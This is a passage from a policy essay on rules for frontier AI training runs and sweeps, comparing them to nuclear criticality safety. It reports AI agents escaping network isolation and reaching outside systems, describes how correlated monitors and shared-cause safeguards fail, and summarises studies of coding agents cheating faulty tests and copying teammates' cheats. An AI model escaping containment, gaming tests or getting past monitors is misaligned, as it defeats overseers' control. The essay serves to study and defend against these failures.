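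This event comes closer than any other in 2026 to an accident in a routine experiment. The agent was being trained to search, not tested for hacking ability, in an environment that its developers believed was closed, and it did something their safety case had ruled out. No one has reported that it crossed a capability threshold, and the harm seems to have been slight. The run was also not a small one in a sweep. The developers' mistake was an assumption about the environment rather than a forecast of the model's abilities, although a less able model might never have found the gap.

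### Safety cases for training runs

On 28 September, eight days after the incident, OpenAI published guidelines for its own frontier reinforcement learning runs. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that a developer should need structured safety documentation before continuing any such run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, which the company calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI concedes that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard because each new level of capability brings unforeseen complexity.

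Safety cases usually concern a finished product. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define them as defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already suggested that developers should also explain why their systems are safe enough to develop, which included training and fine-tuning. Because the system changes during training, a safety case for training has to depend less on what the model can do now and more on the environment and the monitoring.

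*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives the fullest description of OpenAI's guidelines. The safety case must be ready before a run starts or continues, and it covers three layers of protection.

The first layer is alignment training. People and automated agents review the training data and scoring, and fix tasks where a model could get a high score by cheating. They also look for signs that the model has detected a test and changed its behaviour in response.

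The second is containment. Staff harden the sandbox in which the model acts and the research systems that host it, and keep attacking both to find weaknesses. They must preserve a tamper-proof record of everything agents do in training, evaluations and internal use.

The third is monitoring that catches as many known kinds of misbehaviour as possible. If nobody acknowledges an urgent alert by its deadline, the run pauses automatically.

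The September guidelines set a stricter procedure for approving a run than OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework*. Under that framework, an internal advisory group recommended safeguards, OpenAI's leaders could approve or reject its advice, and a board committee oversaw their decisions. Under the guidelines, another team member writes a dissent, looking for flaws in the safety case and estimating the risk independently. The team running the training must reply. The case then goes to senior reviewers, including the chief scientist, the head of safety and a head or vice-president of research, any one of whom can veto the run.

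Schreiber proposed a similar veto at Los Alamos in 1946. A veto protects against a majority that wants to go ahead, but the reviewers at an AI laboratory all work for the same company and face the same pressure to release models. The guidelines try to offset this pressure by making a senior leader answerable for each run's safety case and for the response to any incident, and by counting safety work in performance reviews. They also give internal oversight bodies access to the safety case, and auditors enough access to check its claims.

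The discovery of a new vulnerability can also invalidate a safety case during a run, and OpenAI must then carry out a plan to pause every affected run. The company did much the same in September, when it stopped all comparable work because one assumption was false. After a serious incident, researchers are to repeat parts of the training with selected changes to find out how the behaviour arose, and OpenAI is to publish the conclusions.

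OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them, and it expected to revise them within weeks. They are the company's own rules, which it can change.

### Review between stages and the stop system

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the company's safeguards for research, internal use and public release. A model must pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. Frontier training runs no longer have live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the barriers. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

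A model must pass a review to move from one stage to the next. A model from a sweep may never leave the research stage, because the team deletes it or only records its score, and it is then never reviewed. Such a model is subject only to the safeguards that operate during research: isolation, monitoring and the ability to stop the job.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system for stopping model output. The system is connected to every research job in which a model produces output, including the attempts a model makes during training, evaluations and data processing. It halts the output within 35 seconds of someone deciding to intervene. It is designed to keep working when other systems fail, and if it fails itself, the models' output stops. The Pajarito machines followed the same principle by letting the core drop away when they lost power.

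The 35 seconds are measured from the decision to stop the output, and this is usually the shortest part of the delay. In the September incident, as much as 18 minutes may have passed before a person received the alert, and stopping the output in 35 seconds would have added about 3 per cent to that. Under the August procedure, staff could have another half-hour to decide whether an urgent alert was false. A faster stop is still useful, especially if the earlier system failed when OpenAI needed it, but faster detection would save more time. The automatic halt after a network breach is valuable because it requires no human decision.

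### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic took a different position on pausing. In August it argued that the safeguards it already had made a pause unnecessary.

That summer, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity evaluations and disclosed three incidents in which its models had reached real outside systems, 北京商报 reports. All three occurred in test environments that outside partners ran with misconfigured network isolation. The two affected companies did not notice until Anthropic told them.

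Three incidents in 141,000 runs is a rate of about one in 47,000. Even at that low rate, a company that carries out evaluations on this scale should expect a few such incidents, and neither Anthropic nor the affected companies recognised these three at the time. The errors were in partners' systems, so they are not evidence that Anthropic's own training environment was unsafe, but they show that the safeguards around a model can be weaker in one place than in another.

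Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability, froze the configuration of some reinforcement learning environments and paused non-essential training. Its disagreement with OpenAI was therefore partly about how much to stop. Freezing a configuration is more selective than a general pause, and it is well suited to the risk of small changes with large effects because it rules out those changes while letting existing work continue.

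Besides alert thresholds, the September 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's framework provides for a safety case review before the company releases a model that has reached a capability threshold. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, it extends the review to large internal deployments. A training experiment is not a large internal deployment, so the review would normally come after the experiment.

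### Critics inside and outside the companies

Two OpenAI employees had warned senior executives about security months before July, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). Executives told them that tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that models could be released on time. In early October, Tuoi Tre News' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* (2026) reported that a safety employee had resigned and blamed a fast-moving culture for increasing the risk of failures. If The New York Times' account is right, OpenAI's main problem before July was that nobody had to act on the warnings it received. The written dissent addresses this problem because the training team must answer it.

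But someone has to be willing to write a dissent. Later in the autumn, OpenAI dismissed three safety and alignment researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, one of whom had helped to lead its work on safety cases. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they told the company's oversight bodies that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They argued that conduct considered normal a month earlier had become grounds for dismissal, which left everyone unsure what was allowed. They are a party to the dispute, and they deny having been the source of a leak to the press. Whatever the reasons for the dismissals, employees who are unsure what they may say will probably write more cautious dissents.

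The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* reported that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The best-known complaint against Google DeepMind dates from August 2025, when *TIME* reported that 60 British parliamentarians had accused Google of breaking a safety pledge by making Gemini 2.5 Pro available before it published details of the safety tests.

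### Experiments under the companies' rules

According to METR's comparison, many company policies include a commitment to halt development if a dangerous capability emerges before the developer has suitable safeguards. This commitment covers every experiment in principle, but a company has to notice the capability before it can act, so the commitment's effect depends on which models the company tests.

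OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* applies to a Critical model even during development, but it ties routine tests to deployments, so it would not require anyone to test the 37th run of a sweep. OpenAI did test Astra before release, but Astra was a major model intended for the public, which gave the company strong reason to test it early.

The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI published in May 2026 to comply with European and Californian law, is narrower. Its risk assessments apply to models that the company has deployed externally, and "in some cases internally" where a model might get around human oversight. Assessment "may" take place during development. OpenAI also says it may run lighter tests from time to time, for example when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe that a model's risks have materially changed. The second example could cover an experiment with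 surprising results, but only after someone had noticed them.

OpenAI's newer rules are broader. The September guidelines cover frontier reinforcement learning runs whether or not the company plans to release the result. They clearly apply to a run like the one it held back in August, but it is less clear whether a two-day experiment on a frontier model counts as a frontier run. The monitoring rule covers such an experiment if the model uses tools, and the stop system covers it whenever the model produces output.

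These later rules are voluntary. TensorFeed, an AI news site, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic each now maintain a policy they can revise whenever they like and a separate compliance framework tied to the law. Anthropic's compliance framework dates from December 2025. OpenAI's stricter rules on training are in its voluntary policy. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that in August the company was already rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*.

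### California and the European Union

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes the original training and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, so a small experiment can take a model over the threshold if its earlier training came close.

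Suppose a developer has a checkpoint that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and tries 40 reinforcement learning recipes on it, each using 10²³ operations. Every resulting model has a total of 2.001 × 10²⁶ operations and counts as a frontier model, although each experiment was tiny. If the developer instead trains 40 small models from scratch with 10²³ operations each, none of them counts, because each uses a thousandth of the legal threshold of 10²⁶ operations and the threshold applies to each model separately.

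The law places few duties on developers of frontier models before release. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines by harms such as more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage from one incident. It must also publish a report before deploying a new frontier model, and regularly send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. A long-running internal agent clearly counts as internal use, but whether a model in a two-day training experiment does is open to interpretation.

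Developers must also report critical safety incidents, which involve death or injury, a catastrophe that has occurred, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Unexpectedly crossing a capability threshold in a training run does not by itself count as such an incident.

European law applies from a lower level of computing, 10²⁵ operations, and covers development more closely. Companies can show compliance with the AI Act by following the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which commits signatories to assessing a model's systemic risks throughout its life. Signatories must set trigger points for lighter evaluations, and these can be based on elapsed time, training computation or the stage of development. A company could therefore schedule a test after every fixed amount of reinforcement learning. Neither of the occasions given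 as examples in OpenAI's own framework is of this kind.

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market, so the Code covers development only as part of a product's history. The Code largely does not apply to an experimental model that the company never intends to sell, however capable that model turns out to be.

### Amodei's proposals

In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown, though he opposes a general pause. He outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Leading developers would have to assess their risks and submit to outside testing. Evaluators would work inside the companies, and the government could block training that it considered too risky. After producing a much stronger model, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

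Two of these measures would cover more of the development process than present law does. Evaluators inside a company could learn about an experiment that never led to a product, if their access extended beyond models awaiting release. The waiting period would affect sweeps indirectly. A powerful new model could not design or run the next round of experiments until the wait was over, but researchers could still run the same sweep themselves. The power to block training is better suited to large runs, which a company plans long in advance and an official can examine one at a time, than to hundreds of short runs a week.

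The political prospects are uncertain. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the September call. OpenAI has an interest in common rules. It said its own pause had put it at a disadvantage against other developers, according to the summary *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*. President Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", as Condon reported. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that it would serve the companies it was supposed to restrain.

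The table compares how the rules treat two kinds of small experiment.

| Rule | Small model trained from nothing | Short run on a frontier checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) | No routine test | Safeguards if the model is known to be Critical |
| OpenAI's monitoring rule (August) | Not covered below Sol's level | Covered if the model uses tools |
| OpenAI's safety-case guidelines (September) | Not covered | Unclear |
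| OpenAI's stop system (November) | Covered when the model produces output | Covered when the model produces output |
| SB 53 | Not covered | A frontier model, but with few duties before release |
| EU Code of Practice | Not covered | Covered mainly as part of developing a product |
| Amodei's proposals (November) | Probably not covered | Depends on the evaluators' access |

Leaving out small models trained from scratch is reasonable for now, because they are very unlikely to learn anything dangerous. Short runs on frontier checkpoints are more concerning, because they start with a model that may already be just below a threshold, and reinforcement learning can improve a skill abruptly. The K2 Team's reinforcement learning for its largest model took less than five days, so a review every three months could miss many such runs. Of the rules in force, OpenAI's monitoring requirement fits these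 experiments best, but it is meant to detect harmful actions, so it might miss a model that became far better at hacking during a run but behaved well throughout.

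## Which criticality rules fit sweeps and training runs

A short reinforcement learning run on a frontier checkpoint is the AI experiment most like a nuclear critical experiment. In both, the team starts with something that may already be near a limit, changes it slightly and looks at the result. Each nuclear rule worked because of some feature of the hazard or the people handling it, so an AI developer can borrow the rule only where that feature is also present.

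### How far the comparison holds

According to Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026), David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, left the company and argued in *The Atlantic* that AI laboratories should run like nuclear plants. He wanted frontier model releases to have "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" (quoted in Chen, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, 2026). Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants* reports that he also held up aviation as a model.

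A critical experiment is a closer parallel to a sweep than a power plant is, because the people doing the experiment are still trying to find out where the limit is. A power plant's engineers already know how the reactor will behave and run it in much the same way every day.

OpenAI is more guarded than Robinson and doubts that it can make safety cases as rigorous as those for nuclear power. This doubt is reasonable because known physics explains the process accidents, while AI developers keep encountering behaviour they had not planned for.

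A nuclear assembly is critical when its multiplication factor, k, equals 1, whatever its shape or material, but no such equation exists for a capability threshold. Perrier models AI risk around a similar critical value but doesn't specify whether the quantity that reaches it is computation, data, the strength of an attack or something else. Unless that quantity is known, nobody can calculate how far an AI model is from its threshold.

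Crossing a capability threshold also harms nobody by itself. A supercritical assembly irradiates the people beside it at once, but a model does no harm until someone runs or steals it, so its developer has time to act that Slotin did not have. This protection is incomplete because testing a model means running it, and OpenAI's models compromised Hugging Face's systems during such a test. Harm from a model could also spread further. McLaughlin and colleagues compare criticality accidents to small bench-top chemical explosions, which mainly endanger workers. A thief, by contrast, can copy a model and use it anywhere.

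The extra time is useful only if the developer knows that the model has crossed the threshold. A neutron counter responds within seconds or minutes, but OpenAI took 25 days to go from suspecting that Astra was Critical to concluding that it was.

A developer can delete a dangerous model's parameters, which a laboratory cannot do with plutonium. But the model may already have written training data for other models or graded their work. Under OpenAI's September guidelines, a developer should be able to trace all such uses of a misaligned model. Even after the deletion, anyone with the starting checkpoint, the code and the settings can probably train a similar model.

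The resemblance is closer in how people make mistakes. Experienced crews made small changes to assemblies they knew, expected small effects and skipped a measurement, sometimes because they were in a hurry. AI developers also make small changes to familiar setups, and the same recipe can have very different effects on different checkpoints. OpenAI's executives reportedly told worried employees that tests had to proceed quickly. Most runs in a sweep are not tested for dangerous skills.

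Even here there are reasons for caution. McLaughlin and colleagues note that many process accidents happened during non-routine work, but consider the numbers too small for a firm conclusion. No one has reported a dangerous capability first appearing in a routine sweep. Koessler and colleagues suggested in 2024 that the risks might come largely from a few high-stakes decisions, such as whether to start a large training run or release a model. If so, rules for sweeps would prevent little harm. That view fits pretraining better than reinforcement learning, where a small run can start from a model produced by a large one.

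The comparison therefore supports borrowing precautions against human error more than it supports borrowing numbers from reactor physics.

| Rule | Condition that made it work | Does AI training meet it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the unmeasured as over the limit | Crews could take precautions before measuring | Yes | Carries over |
| Advance in measured steps | Readings led to a known end point | No, but developers can go back a step | Carries over if changed |
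| Keep a margin | Analysts had test cases with a known answer | No | Does not carry over |
| Never work alone | The second person erred independently and could stop the work | Sometimes | Carries over if changed |
| No hands-on assembly | Distance weakened the hazard, whatever caused it | Partly | Carries over if changed |
| Scram | The hazard ended when the parts separated | Yes, while the model is contained | Carries over |
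| Double contingency | The two failures had no common cause | Seldom | Carries over if changed |

### Treat the unmeasured as over the limit

The Soviet rule of assuming that every unmeasured system is critical was practical because a crew could leave the room before knowing k. A developer can likewise isolate and monitor a run before anyone has tested the model. The rule fits runs that start near a threshold, but applying it to every model would mean isolating and monitoring even a ten-million-parameter puzzle solver, so a developer also needs a level below which it doesn't apply. OpenAI's monitoring rule sets that level at the capability of GPT-5.6 Sol.

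Whenever a model's parameters change, the changed model is unmeasured. In December 1949, an operator at Los Alamos was testing two new control rods in a small reactor. He lifted them one at a time, which was safe because either rod alone could keep the reactor subcritical. Then he lifted both, and the reactor went slightly past prompt critical. He did not notice at first because every instrument except a thermometer was off.

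Merging models, as the K2 Team did, is a similar step. Tests of the five original models would not have measured what the merged model could do. New tools can also give a model abilities that earlier tests didn't measure, without changing its parameters.

Measurement also gives less assurance about a model than about a fissile assembly, because a test sets only a lower bound on what the model can do. Some precautions should stay in place even after a run passes its tests.

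### Advance in measured steps

AI developers have no fixed end point like the zero on an inverse multiplication plot, so they cannot tell how large a step is safe. But unlike the physicists, they can return to the previous checkpoint. Training in steps can therefore limit how far a mistake goes, even though it doesn't let developers predict where the threshold is.

The increase in computation between tests matters because a capability can emerge between them. *A Brief Assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* points out that in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the input, emerged fully over a fivefold increase in computation. It concludes that a model's risk could conceivably change over a threefold increase or less. A developer who tests at every doubling would test at least twice during a fivefold increase. Testing at every fourfold increase guarantees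 only one test in that range, and testing at every sixfold increase could miss the range entirely.

A rule that requires a test each time total training compute doubles hardly applies to reinforcement learning on a finished checkpoint. A run of 10²³ operations on a checkpoint that took 2 × 10²⁶ adds 0.05 per cent to the total, so it would never trigger a test. The rule would have to measure the reinforcement learning itself, for example by the number of updates or, as in the experiments with puzzle games, by the number of successful attempts at a skill.

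The crew at Hanford moved a control rod before their last reading had settled. A team makes the same mistake if it starts its next run while people are still testing the previous one, but waiting for the results can slow the work a great deal. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the company's 2023 draft, describes a procedure in which testers fine-tune the model for dangerous skills before evaluating it. If such a test takes weeks and the training takes five days, no team will do one after each step. A more realistic schedule has quick tests during a run and a full test before anyone builds on the result.

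Developers can also expand a model's use in steps. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a long-running model revealed failures that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, then used the failures to build new tests. The step was small enough to reverse, but the company had to expose its own systems to the model to find the failures.

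### Keep a margin

Criticality analysts use benchmark experiments to help set safety margins, but AI developers have no comparable collection of models known to be exactly at a capability threshold. The closest equivalent is models that hide an ability unless given a password, but developers can use these to test only how well people can recover the ability, not whether the threshold is in the right place.

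In a fuel plant, the margin also allows people to work beside the material. The equivalent in AI training would be to let a model run with ordinary network access because it had scored safely below an alert threshold. But a jump in capability like Claude Mythos Preview's could use up the whole margin before the next test.

In this sense the rule does not apply to AI training. A safety buffer can still give a company time to prepare, as it did for Google DeepMind in 2025, but a score below the alert threshold is not a good reason to remove containment.

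### Never work alone

The accident reports give mixed support for this rule, because the second person sometimes made the same mistake as the first. For example, two people made the same error before the eleventh plate was added to the Jemima assembly.

AI models used as reviewers can make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had made them.

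Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to judge which of two answers was better. They converted n judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. Ten open-weight judges with a correlation of 0.21 provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges.

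Suppose reviewers of a training plan made mistakes in the same way, and the first reviewer missed 8 per cent of dangerous flaws. If the two reviewers' miss rates are p and q, the chance that both miss a flaw is

pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

| Second reviewer | Own miss rate | Error correlation | Both miss the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 8% |
| Equally good and fully independent | 8% | 0 | 0.6% |
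| Another frontier model | 8% | 0.56 | 4.8% |
| A weaker open-weight model | 34% | 0.07 | 3.6% |

The last two rows use the correlations and approximate accuracies that Hossain and colleagues measured. The weaker model would catch slightly more of the missed flaws than another frontier model would, because it makes different mistakes. If its errors were evenly spread, it would also object to about a third of sound plans, and someone would have to check these false alarms. In a simple majority vote, the three frontier judges were still slightly more accurate than a mixed group of eleven.

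Changing the type of AI reviewer does not reliably solve the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and a different kind of judging model. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), two models checked the same claims. Reading the models' internal activity instead of their written answers reduced the share of false claims that both accepted from 13.3 to 9.1 per cent. But this improvement came from better accuracy, and the remaining errors were at least as correlated as before.

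None of this research measured whether a human and an AI reviewer overlook the same flaws in a training plan. A human reviewer has not learned from an AI model's training data, but may share the team's briefing, deadline and assumptions. Whoever writes the dissent under OpenAI's guidelines may share them too. If the team used one model to draft both the safety case and the dissent, both could easily have the same gap.

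The rule carries over if reviewers form their own estimates from the raw results before they see anyone else's, and if any one of them can stop the run. A company can also check whether the reviewers are independent. Hossain and colleagues recommend looking for shared mistakes on a small set of trusted examples. If a company tests two reviewers on 50 deliberately flawed plans and each misses 8 per cent, it should expect both to miss the same plan in an average of 0.3 cases if their errors are independent, and 2.4 if their errors are as closely correlated as those of the frontier judges.

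### No hands-on assembly

Paxton recalled that at the first accidental burst at Pajarito, the person at the controls exclaimed "a disaster!", although distance had kept everyone safe.

In AI, the counterpart of keeping people at a distance is isolating the model, since moving researchers away from the computers would achieve nothing. A model in training should have no path to the internet, to passwords or to the systems the company uses for other work. Researchers should not copy a frontier checkpoint to a less protected machine, even for a quick experiment.

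The rule needs changing because isolation is less dependable than distance. Unlike neutrons, an AI agent can look for gaps in the barrier around it, and OpenAI's search agent found one in its network restrictions in September. People therefore have to keep attacking the barrier to find its weaknesses. Isolation also has to prevent theft, since a stolen model can do harm long after the experiment ends.

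### Scram

A scram worked because the chain reaction died away once the parts were far enough apart. In solid metal, a scram was often too slow to prevent the first burst, which ended when the metal heated and expanded. AI incidents usually develop over minutes or hours, so a fast stop can help an AI developer more than it could have helped Slotin. But a model has nothing like thermal expansion to stop it if the developer doesn't.

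The rule applies to AI as long as the model runs only on the developer's computers. A stop order cannot halt a stolen copy, or a program that an agent has already started on someone else's machine.

Developers should also rehearse stopping runs, because an emergency shutdown (a scram) can itself cause an accident, as one did at Los Alamos in 1951. An agent stopped halfway through a task might leave a connection open or a protective setting switched off. Stopping agents during harmless test tasks would reveal some of these problems.

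OpenAI's automatic stop responds to what a model does, so sweeps need another trigger for a model that gains a dangerous skill but behaves well. A sharp rise in the model's score on a quick test of that skill could pause the run until someone has looked at it.

### Double contingency

OpenAI's safety case for the September search run came close to double contingency, since monitoring served as a second safeguard behind the network barrier. When the barrier failed, OpenAI did what a criticality specialist would also want and stopped all comparable work instead of relying on monitoring alone.

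Two independent safeguards that each fail once in 100 attempts will fail together once in 10,000. If their errors were as correlated as those Hossain and colleagues measured among frontier judges, they would fail together about once in 180.

AI safeguards often share causes of failure. The monitor may be closely related to the model it watches, and one misconfigured server may control both network access and logging. A capable agent could also defeat the first safeguard and then look for a way past the second, so the failures may not be chance events.

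The rule applies to AI training if developers count only safeguards with no common cause of failure. At least one safeguard should not depend on an AI model's judgment. Having no network connection, like using a vessel too narrow for its contents to go critical, works even if everyone involved has misunderstood the situation.

### A sweep of 64 runs

Suppose that a team starts from a frontier checkpoint and tries 64 short reinforcement learning runs with different settings and random seeds. Each has a 1 per cent chance of ending above a capability threshold, independently of the others. The figure is invented, and nobody has measured the real one. The chance that at least one run crosses is

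1 − 0.99⁶⁴ = 0.47

The team then chooses one run to build on. If the choice has nothing to do with the dangerous skill, the chosen model has a 1 per cent chance of being over the threshold. A team that tests only that model will probably find nothing, although there is a 47 per cent chance that at least one of the other 63 has crossed.

To compare the alternatives, suppose that each run takes 1,000 processor-hours, a full test takes 500, and a quick screen for unusual scores takes 10. The screen flags 60 per cent of the runs above the threshold and 5 per cent of the rest. For simplicity, suppose also that the full test catches every run above the threshold.

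| Runs that get a full test | Average number of full tests | Testing cost as a share of the sweep | Chance of an unnoticed crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chosen run | 1 | 0.8% | 47% |
| A random 16 | 16 | 12.5% | 38% |
| Runs with unusual scores on the screen | 3.6 | 3.8% | 23% |
| All 64 | 64 | 50% | 0% |

A random sample is inefficient here because most of its tests go to ordinary runs. Screening every run takes less than a third of the resources and misses fewer crossings. The team should also give the chosen run a full test whatever its score, because people will use that model and develop it further.

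How much screening helps depends on what the screen measures. If it caught only 20 per cent of the dangerous runs, the chance of an unnoticed crossing would be 40 per cent. General training loss would be a poor measure, because in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues it did not reveal which runs had succeeded. The screen needs to include at least a few tasks that use the skill in question.

Testing a random sample of unflagged runs would help the company learn how good its screen is, but slowly. With eight extra full tests per sweep, it would find a missed run about once in 30 sweeps. Companies would learn faster if they pooled their results.

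The runs in a sweep are not fully independent, because they share a starting checkpoint and much of their code and data. If all 64 always crossed the threshold together or not at all, the chance of any crossing would be 1 per cent and testing one run would be enough. When the random seed determines whether a model learns a skill, the runs behave more like independent draws. A team should therefore spread its full tests across different settings and seeds instead of testing several runs with similar settings.

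A much smaller risk per run can also add up. If each run had a 0.01 per cent chance of a crossing, a sweep of 64 runs would have a less than 1 per cent chance of containing one. A company that carried out 100 such sweeps in a year would again have a 47 per cent chance of at least one crossing.

A team can begin by testing its starting checkpoint. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers behind the frontier, starts with inexpensive preliminary evaluations and sets separate thresholds for general capability, early signs of hazard and hazardous capability. A team whose checkpoint was far below the general capability threshold could reasonably skip the full tests, but it would need to check again after a surprising result.

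The team should keep untested models inside the isolated cluster and delete them after a fixed period if nobody needs them. A deleted model can't be stolen, but the company may then never learn that one of its ordinary recipes had crossed a threshold, so it should save each model's settings and screening scores.

### Sweeps launched by AI agents

An AI agent can launch a sweep, read the scores and start another without waiting for a person. If agents also share a record of their work and one finds a way around a safety check, the others can copy it.

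In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested how cheating spreads among coding agents. In 17 experiments, about 20,000 agents worked on programming problems in which one test was faulty. Agents could pass only by writing code that fitted the faulty test, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault.

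Four per cent of agents cheated when the shared record contained only honest work, compared with 94 per cent when it showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. Rejecting cheats did not stop them from influencing other agents. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected.

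Some agents cheated without seeing an example of cheating. When Vaid told single agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. An agent running a sweep might respond similarly if told that any run passing the safety screen may continue. It could shorten the screen or choose a checkpoint that happened to score low. This is a conjecture, because no agent in these experiments was running a sweep.

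The models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. Mawer (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, planted an approved cheat in a software project and ran the coding agent Claude Code on it 200 times. The agent never copied the cheat. Mawer attributes the difference from Vaid's main result to the rules for accepting work, but the choice of model could also explain it, since Vaid's Claude agents did not cheat either. Vaid cites other research in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than GPT-5.5.

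No agent removed the cheat in any of Mawer's 200 runs. Like the people who watched Slotin, the agents did nothing wrong themselves but left the hazard in place. The American Nuclear Society lists "a healthy questioning attitude" among the reasons that criticality accidents became rarer. Developers should not assume that an agent has this attitude because it behaves well.

Vaid's experiments suggest several precautions for sweeps:

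- Take rejected workarounds out of the record that other agents read. A rejection label leaves the method on view.
- Start each sweep with a fresh agent. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation. When a new agent took over with only written notes, the rate was 39 per cent, close to the 32 per cent among agents that had started with an empty record.
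- Post warnings early. With one cheater in the team, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Once the record had accepted the cheat, 82 per cent cheated despite a warning.

Agents should not be able to change the tests, the monitoring or the stop system. A person can approve the starting checkpoint, the range of settings, the tools and the total computation, and let agents choose individual runs within those limits. Similarly, under the standard for critical experiments, someone independent reviews a programme of work, and the experimenters then rearrange the assembly as needed.

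The number of sweeps also needs a limit. A testing team that can complete 18 full tests a week can keep up with about five sweeps like the one in the example. An agent could launch more than that in a night, so the system should block new sweeps while too many flagged runs are waiting to be tested.

### The cost to safety research

Safety researchers run sweeps too. They train models to misbehave to study the causes, and fine-tune models to bring out hidden abilities. Rules for risky experiments could therefore delay work that would make AI safer. This has already happened to some extent, since OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experiments after its large reinforcement learning run restarted.

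A rule limited to checkpoints near a threshold would not affect much of this research, because the models are too small. Rao and colleagues studied emergent misalignment in a model with 14 billion parameters, and other safety experiments use smaller ones. In the example above, screening and follow-up tests added 3.8 per cent to the cost of a sweep, although real tests might need scarce experts as well as processors.

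The objection is stronger for safety research on frontier checkpoints. These experiments may be the most informative and also the most dangerous, because researchers may need to remove a model's safeguards or train it in a harmful skill, and a good purpose does not make such a model safer. The nuclear laboratories dealt with a similar conflict by building places such as the Kiva, where an accidental burst would hurt nobody. An AI company could provide a well-isolated cluster for safety research and approve a whole series of experiments at a time.

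Strict rules can also discourage people from reporting surprises, as in the fatal process accident that followed a supervisor's secret improvisation. McLaughlin and colleagues recommend policies that encourage people to report their own mistakes and that "err on the side of learning more, not punishing more". If an unusual score automatically delayed a research team by two weeks, the team would have a reason to run fewer tests. A short pause, with testers from outside the team and computing time to make up for the delay, would give the team less reason to avoid testing.
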